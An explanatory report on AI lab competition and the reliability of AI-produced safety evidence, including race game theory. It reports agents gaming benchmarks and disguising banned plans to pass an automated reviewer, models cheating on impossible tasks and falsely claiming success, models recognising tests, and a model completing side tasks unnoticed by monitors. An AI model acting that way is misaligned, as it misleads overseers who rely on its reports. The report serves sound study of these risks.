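# Competition between AI labs and the pressure to act on unchecked AI-generated safety claims

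## What does it mean to act on a safety claim that nobody has checked?

A handful of companies, known as labs, build the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Before a lab trains, uses or sells a model, it tries to establish whether the model is safe enough for the purpose. For most of the field's history people did that work, but the labs' own models now do a growing part of it. They write test scenarios, run experiments, interpret the results and draft conclusions, usually as agents, which are copies of a model that work through long tasks with little supervision. A lab can therefore have a safety finding that no person has examined in any depth while its competitors work on their next models.

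### Claims and checks

An AI-generated safety claim is a statement that an AI system, or a method for making one safe, is safe enough, where the statement rests mainly on research, tests or analysis that AI systems did. Suppose a lab finds that its newest model sometimes deceives people, for instance by reporting that it has finished a task when it has not. The lab sets a few hundred agents to work on the problem. A week later they report that a new training method has removed the deception. As evidence they offer 2,000 test conversations in which a lie would have paid off: the old model lied in 300 of them, the retrained model in none. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

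The agents measured how often the model lied in those conversations, but their claim also covers how it behaves everywhere else. The measurement could fail to support that claim for several reasons. The model may have learned to recognise when it is being tested. The scoring program may have missed a subtler kind of lie. The agents may have tried forty methods and reported the one that happened to score well.

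In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue that the difficulty lies in this step from measurement to conclusion. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests, and somebody has to judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one that lacks clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Writing the experiment's code is easier, because experts can agree on whether it runs correctly. The deception finding would then be one of many in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

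Validation means checking a claim independently of whatever produced it. For the deception finding, a lab could ask its researchers to read a sample of the conversations and the scoring code. It could have a separate team apply the method again, preferably to a different model. Or it could write down what the claim predicts in situations the agents never tested, then see whether the prediction holds in new tests or in use. Until the lab has done one of these, the claim is unvalidated, though it may still be true. If it is true, a lab that waits for validation gains only confidence in it.

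A team cannot replicate a run without its records, and developers of AI research systems often don't release them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 runnable systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. The survey covers public systems, so the labs may keep better records internally. Another check, asking a second copy of the same model for its opinion, is quick, but the two copies share training data and probably blind spots. Such shared mistakes, called correlated errors, make the copies' agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

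Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a real case that resembles the invented one. The company set agents to work on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored solutions by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", so a lab that had relied on the 97% before trying the method at full scale would have trusted it too much.

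Validation also takes time, and the lab's models change in the meantime. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic published another risk report in August, and METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time this review came out, Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

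### The decisions that rest on a claim

A lab acts on a safety claim when it does something it would otherwise have put off or refused to do. The earliest decision is whether to start a training run. If the lab believes the deception finding, it can build the new method into its next model and begin pretraining, the long and expensive first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. If it has doubts, it can delay the run. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest to strengthen its safeguards.

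The next decision is whether to deploy a model internally, which means using it inside the company, including to build the next model, before any public release. Bowkis and colleagues describe how mistakes in this decision compound. One generation of agents works with human researchers to assess the next, and if the assessment is good enough, the new agents join the workforce that assesses the generation after them. A mistaken clearance therefore puts a model nobody should have trusted to work on the evidence for the following step. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but here the lab may already have deployed the misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

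Anthropic also announced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a new frontier model, during which it will not use the model to make future models more capable. According to Reuters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that safety, security and alignment work are exempt. So a new model may start producing safety research on its first day, before anyone has had much time to study the model.

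Public release is the decision outsiders can see. The remaining decision, relaxing a safeguard, is probably the easiest to overlook because it can be as small as a changed setting. A lab that trusted the deception finding might read fewer of the model's transcripts or run it in a less restricted computing environment.

The harm from acting on a false finding depends on the decision it supports. If the lab had already decided to release the model and adds the new training method as an extra precaution, it has only wasted some effort, unless the method taught the model to hide its lies better, which would be harmful. But if the lab had held the model back because it was deceptive, and releases it because of the finding, the public gets a deceptive model.

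Labs do take precautions based on unconfirmed evidence. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it moved the model into more secure research environments without waiting for confirmation. In November Anthropic went further and acted on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which the company tells investors it has met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research "based on what we expect from future models". When such a claim is wrong, the main loss is usually time.

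Competition favours claims that justify going ahead, because it puts labs under pressure to save time. A lab under that pressure has a motive to accept thin evidence that a model is safe, which saves it weeks, and to ask for more evidence when a finding suggests the model may be dangerous, which would delay it by weeks. However, caution can be less disruptive than it looks. In the week after OpenAI's August restrictions, the computing power it gave to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%, but its researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, and the total in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

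### How much research AI systems now do

Unchecked claims matter more as AI systems do more research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company rates tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time.

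OpenAI made a comparable announcement the same month. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) says that, by the company's own measurements, it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November that agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

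These numbers describe research in general, most of which has little to do with safety. During a sample week in July, Anthropic put about 6% of its research computing into safety work, and about 12% of the computing behind its AI-driven research. Much of what agents produce is code, which a team can test. Even so, Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and a judgement about whether a model still deceives people is harder to check than code. It is reasonable to expect a validation backlog, meaning safety claims waiting to be checked, though none of these figures measures one directly. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, where automated systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a person. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics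 for this problem, because existing data may not show whether oversight of AI research can keep pace as that research accelerates.

The labs produced nearly all of these numbers themselves. Anthropic built its index from its own Slack messages and documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks with the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of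 the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check METR's assessment.

### Two labs in a race

Economists and game theorists use "race" to mean a contest in which finishing before rivals is worth more than finishing after them, and being careful takes time. Anthropic describes its position in a way that fits this definition, warning that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

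A small example with invented numbers shows the pressure. Two labs each hold an unvalidated claim that their next model is safe, and each can wait for validation or proceed at once. The lab that finishes first gains 10 and the other gains 2. If they finish together, each has an expected gain of 6. Each lab that proceeds without validation also adds a risk of an accident that would hurt both, with an expected loss of 3 to each. In each cell of the table, lab A's result comes first.

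| | Lab B waits | Lab B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| Lab A proceeds | 7, −1 | 0, 0 |

If lab B waits, lab A gets 7 by proceeding and 6 by waiting. If lab B proceeds, lab A gets 0 by proceeding and −1 by waiting. Lab A does better by proceeding in both cases, and the same holds for lab B. So both proceed and get 0, although each would have gotten 6 if both had waited. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

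A race need not end this way. If the expected loss rises from 3 to 5, each lab does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait. The labs switch from proceeding to waiting at an expected loss of 4, half the difference in payoff between first and second place. Unvalidated claims matter a great deal here because they determine what loss each lab expects. If the true figure is 5 but both labs believe findings that put it at 1, both proceed. Each expects a result of 4, but each lab's true expected result is −4.

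The example assumes two things that are open questions for real labs. One is how much ground, if any, a lab loses to its rivals by waiting for validation. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* calling six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic likewise warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a lab can keep much of its research going while it restricts one model.

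The other is whether rivals can learn anything from a safety claim they cannot verify. If the first lab announces that it has removed deception from its model, the second sees only the announcement, which a lab with a false finding could make just as easily (economists call such messages cheap talk). A claim to have waited can be equally hard to confirm. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, or will see the day the run begins. Publishing more evidence would help, but it can also help the rival build faster. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment for this reason, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

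## How reliable is AI-produced safety evidence before anyone checks it?

A lab risks little by acting on unvalidated claims if nearly all of them are true. The published evidence on how often they are true is indirect, and it looks much better for research questions with a good way to score answers.

### Misleading evidence without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues make the fullest argument for worry. They consider a process in which each generation of agents helps to study the next, and all the research feeds into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. A model is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The assessment could be a safety case, a risk report or one expert's judgement. The lab hopes it will show a low risk, but also needs it to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred models given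 a 1% risk turns out to be scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues ask how a lab could end up confident and wrong even if its agents are not working against it. They set aside the case where researchers find no way to make the next model safe, since the lab would then at least know it had failed. They also set aside the possibility that agents already scheming could sabotage the safety research, so a lab cannot answer the argument by showing that its current agents are loyal.

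Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on the step from measurement to conclusion, where they think human judgement is systematically flawed. Even in physics, expert opinion has been wrong for decades at a time. Most 19th-century physicists believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

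If people train agents on flawed judgements, the agents learn the mistakes, and reviewers of their work are prone to the same mistakes. The result is what Bowkis and colleagues call an output-level failure, in which a study reaches a wrong conclusion and nobody notices. In an aggregation-level failure, each study is correct within its stated uncertainty, but the lab combines the studies badly, for instance by treating them as more independent than they are.

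Human scientists fail in both ways too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch:

- Developers train models partly on human approval, which weeds out the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
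- Agents built from the same model make correlated errors.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the connections between hundreds of studies are hard to trace.
- A much more capable system may rely on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

The last of these is a forecast, while the others already apply to some degree. How much they matter in practice has to be measured, and Bowkis and colleagues give no error rate. They acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch.

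### What a shared flaw does to five studies

Agreement between studies can be weaker evidence when they share an assumption. In a made-up example, a lab has five studies that all conclude a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five rest on one assumption, and that assumption is the only thing that can go wrong, the chance is 20%.

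Real evidence probably falls in between. The table keeps each study's chance of error at 20% and varies how much of that chance comes from a flaw shared by all the studies.

| Chance of a common flaw | Five studies all wrong | Ten studies all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 1% | 1.03% | 1.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

Even a 1% chance of a common flaw makes the five studies about 30 times as likely to mislead the lab as they would be if their errors were independent, and another five studies of the same kind would hardly help. A lab with thousands of agents can easily produce more such studies, but a single study of a different kind would help more. In the bottom row, replacing one of the five studies with one that is just as unreliable but does not share the flaw reduces the chance that all five are wrong from 20% to 4%.

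One plausible common flaw is that models often recognise tests. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will pass any honesty test it recognises. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to *GPT5.5 released*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the model scored 99.6% on one test even though Apollo had given it an incentive to score below 50%. That looks like good behaviour, but in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to underperform, the model remarked that someone was evaluating its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from the later GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is hard to interpret because the later model could be noticing tests less often or just mentioning them less often.

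Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a safety engineering technique in which analysts draw a network showing which uncertainties depend on which. This helps with the dependencies analysts know about. A lab could also have an agent pick a few key studies, which would be easier to combine, but the lab would then be trusting the agent's judgement about which studies matter. Labs that use similar tests may also share flaws.

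### When a benchmark keeps score

There is good evidence that AI agents can do useful safety research under the right conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and jailbreaks (disguising a harmful request so that the model complies). For each problem, the researchers picked a small, openly available model and three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed scoring method. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score.

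The agents never saw the test questions. A separate program did the scoring and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. It also ran a benchmark that the agents had not been told about, and on all ten problems their top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it. Chen and colleagues then tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. In longer conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every problem.

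For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the setup favoured the agents. The researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead is probably luck. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct comparison. They also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

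The approach may also work on much larger models. Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

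This is encouraging for a lab in a hurry, because people had already built most of the check. A lab can test the claim that a method reduces sycophancy on certain benchmarks almost as fast as agents can produce such claims. But how well the result generalises depends on how well people chose the benchmarks. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. A problem that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, and a benchmark for scheming could be misleading, since a scheming model would have a reason to score well on it.

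Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues to explain why their own tasks are comparatively safe to automate, and do not claim to have refuted that paper. They warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The two groups would disagree about how much of a safety case a lab can turn into questions with trustworthy scores. Deciding whether a score is trustworthy is itself one of the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

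The agents also cheated occasionally. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. In ten it wrote training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the automated reviewer (some cases involved more than one of these). None of the flagged methods became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cheating, so the count could miss any trick that the model does not recognise as cheating.

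### When nothing keeps score

Much of the research behind a safety case is open-ended, with no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other sought a way to detect shifts in the data given to a model for tables. Claude Opus 4.8 agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for each question. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

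The agents did almost all the engineering themselves, including surveying the literature, repairing crashing servers and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors recognised some of their own early ideas in the agents' first hypotheses. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then never tried a fundamentally different approach. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. In the data-change project, the agent tried several signals inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could, an inference that Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

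Claiming that a model does not deceive people because a few tests found no deception can be the same kind of overgeneralisation. Kirgis and colleagues did not test such safety claims, but an agent that overgeneralises from six failed signals could just as easily do so from six tests that found no deception.

Automated review was of limited help. An AI reviewer read the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the one about the leap, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was more favourable to early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. It is also unclear how good the stricter reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

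The agents did better on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them. Helper agents misreported or invented results five times, but the supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught the error each time.

The sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they acknowledge could have affected their design and interpretation. The team repeated the data-change project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although the agent used up its whole budget in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models may do better.

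### Cheating and false reports

Agents are less reliable on tasks they cannot complete. Labs measure this by giving models coding tasks that have no honest solution and counting how often they cheat on the tests or falsely claim success. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from 2026 system cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model and its safety tests. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples.

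Telling a model not to cheat sometimes helps a lot and sometimes hardly at all. The instruction cut the cheating rate of Opus 4.7 from 45% to 12.5%, but that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, only from 45% to 37.5%, according to the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. It seems to have backfired on impossible computer-use tasks, where the rate for Opus 4.6 rose from 24.0% to 31.6%, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of a later Anthropic system card.

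These rates come from tasks designed to be impossible, so they overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But some safety research tasks may also be impossible without anyone knowing it. For example, if no available method can remove a model's deceptive behaviour, the lab needs its agents to report that they failed, but current models are most likely to falsely claim success in that situation.

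Cheating can also ruin a measurement that a lab or regulator would like to rely on. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours or about 270 hours, depending on how it counts the cheating, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. OpenAI had caught the cheating through its own monitoring and disclosed it, and METR praised the company for doing so.

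### AI work in the labs' own safety documents

Labs already rely on AI to help produce the evidence they publish. For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and used automated labelling to estimate how often the replies broke its content rules. OpenAI warned that the estimates were imperfect, partly because people's use of its models changes over time.

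In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reports that it used the model extensively "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". It acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure it. Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. But that finding depends on the reliability of its tests, some of which the model may have helped to fix.

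Besides sabotage, Anthropic warns that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Suppose a test keeps crashing and an agent fixes it by making the scoring slightly more lenient. Every result from that test would then look a little better than it should, and a second team using the same code would get the same results and appear to confirm them. The correlated errors in the five-study example could arise in this ordinary way.

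The card also relied on automated audits of thousands of transcripts. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, but judged that none of the problems it found reached a concerning level.

Relying on human judgement instead was also difficult. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, a threshold that would trigger stricter safeguards. By then, the model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level at which they could no longer rule this out on their own. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, the kind of evidence METR criticised in the February risk report. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful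 ones.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, relays commentator Peter Wildeford's complaint about how much of the evaluation Claude models had done themselves. Mowshowitz thinks he would probably have been comfortable with the release after proper testing, but argues that Anthropic had not allowed enough time for it.

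## How do race models explain why rivals cut safety work?

In the earlier example of two labs that could wait or proceed, each lab had to take all of its precautions or none. Real labs can take some of them, and how many they can take depends on how far ahead they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of that choice. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016, and several later models of AI races extend or challenge it.

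### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.

Full safety therefore lowers a team's score by one point, and µ determines how much that point matters. With µ = 10, two teams differ in capability by 3.3 points on average, so cutting precautions seldom changes the winner. With µ = 0.5, the average difference is 0.17 points, and a small cut can decide the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets µ as the difficulty of developing the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

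The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A lab can have high enmity without being hostile, for example if it expects to go bankrupt if a rival wins.

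### How much safety the teams choose

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning gives it s, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it (1 − e)s, so winning is worth es more and the gain from the cut is εes/µ. The cut also raises by ε the chance that the team's AI causes a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, no team gains by cutting safety, even from the maximum, so every team takes full precautions.

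When each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', weak teams take more risk, because cutting safety hurts a team only if it wins, and weak teams rarely win. With two teams and enmity 1, the equilibrium safety level is s = x/2, so a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2 and a team with capability 1.6 chooses 0.8. Even strong teams stop short of full safety, because the risks weak teams take bring the scores closer together. Two teams whose capabilities differ by 0.2 end up with scores only 0.1 apart, so a small cut in safety overtakes twice as many possible rivals as it would if every team were equally careful.

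If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then both its chance of success and its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is how much less it values a rival's success than its own. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. So the leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e.

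Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the capabilities the teams might have. In the table, D stands for en − e + 1, and no safety level can exceed 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability x | x/D | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)D) if µ < D; otherwise Dⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to that |

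With two teams, enmity 1 and µ = 2, the probability of disaster is 0% if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. The next table gives more cases calculated from the same formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
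| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team without that information has to assume it is average, and an average team has a fair chance of winning and so a good reason to make its AI safe. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety work to improve its chances, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind does the same to stay ahead.

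The leader's choice of safety level depends on whether the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams race with enmity 1 and µ = 2, and their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows it is only 0.1 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%. If the capabilities are instead 1.5 and 0.3, the risk with private knowledge is again 25%, but with public knowledge the leader knows its rival is far behind, takes full precautions and runs no risk. At enmity 1, the added risk in close races usually outweighs the reduction in lopsided ones, so public knowledge raises the average risk.

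When µ and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the table's fourth row. Adding teams always raises the risk when teams know either no one's capability or everyone's, unless the risk is zero to begin with. But when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, more teams can make the race slightly safer, because a weak, reckless team wins only if all its rivals are weak too.

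Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that the case where teams know nothing was close to the truth, at a time when nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would get there. Labs now compare their models on public benchmarks and can use each other's products. Amodei describes American labs as rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, they are probably nearer the case where everyone knows the gap and it is small, although each lab's unreleased models remain private.

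### Races that luck can decide

In the Armstrong model, the player with the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed both assumptions in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Their players are two states racing for a military technology, but the set-up is otherwise nearly the same.

A generalization of Armstrong's model adds a number m, called decisiveness, that determines how reliably the better score wins. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. At m = 0 each state has a 50% chance whatever the scores, so neither gains anything by cutting safety. A lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time at m = 6 and 88% of the time at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's,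 in which the higher score always wins.

Danger mostly grows with a race's decisiveness (m), and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in decisive races. In a simulation with enmity 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous when m was above about 6 and safer when m was below that. In less decisive races, luck will probably determine the winner, so two states that learn they are close have little to gain from cutting safety work.

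Some of the historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use fit this quite well. In the 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and by 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that build-up. But the paper offers one case for each of its four combinations of gap and information, chosen to illustrate the model, so the cases don't really test it.

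Whether AI development is a decisive race is debatable. In *Information in risky technology races*, a general-audience summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that top AI labs regularly publish capabilities results and still invest significantly in safety research, contrary to Armstrong's prediction. They think this is because even moderate uncertainty about the path of development makes cutting corners a poor strategy. But according to the paper, decisiveness is probably high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which fairly describes one large language model following another. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

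Their other change lets the loser cause a disaster too, for instance by testing its own version of the technology. The winner's choice then accounts for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest, with γ between 0.5 and 1. Each state now gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. At enmity 1, when neither state knows any capability, the chosen safety level is proportional to γ (as long as it is below the maximum), so it is half as high when both states' choices count equally as when only the winner's counts. This assumption is probably more realistic for AI labs, because a lab in second place can cause a disaster with a model it uses internally.

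### Reading safety as time spent on validation

Armstrong and colleagues don't say what the precautions are. For a lab with a validation backlog, s can naturally be read as the time it spends checking safety claims before acting on them, as a share of the time a full check would take. The reduction in its score is then the ground it loses to rivals while it checks. Others describe the same trade-off in terms of time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

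On this reading, the model explains why a lab could validate too little even if neither it nor its rival is careless or mistaken about the danger. In a two-lab race with public capabilities and enmity 1, if a lab that is 0.3 ahead in capability does more than 30% of a full check, its rival gains by doing almost none and overtaking it.

This reading fails because a team in the model knows its own safety level. If it chooses s = 0.75, it knows it is accepting a 25% chance of disaster. A lab holding unvalidated claims might think its chance of disaster is 25% when it is really 75%, and it can't find out without the validation it is skipping. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement but don't develop it.

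Precautions such as stronger security make a system safer directly, but validating a safety claim lowers the risk only if the claim is false, the check catches the mistake and the lab acts on it. The value of validation therefore depends on how likely the claim is to be false, a probability the Armstrong model doesn't include.

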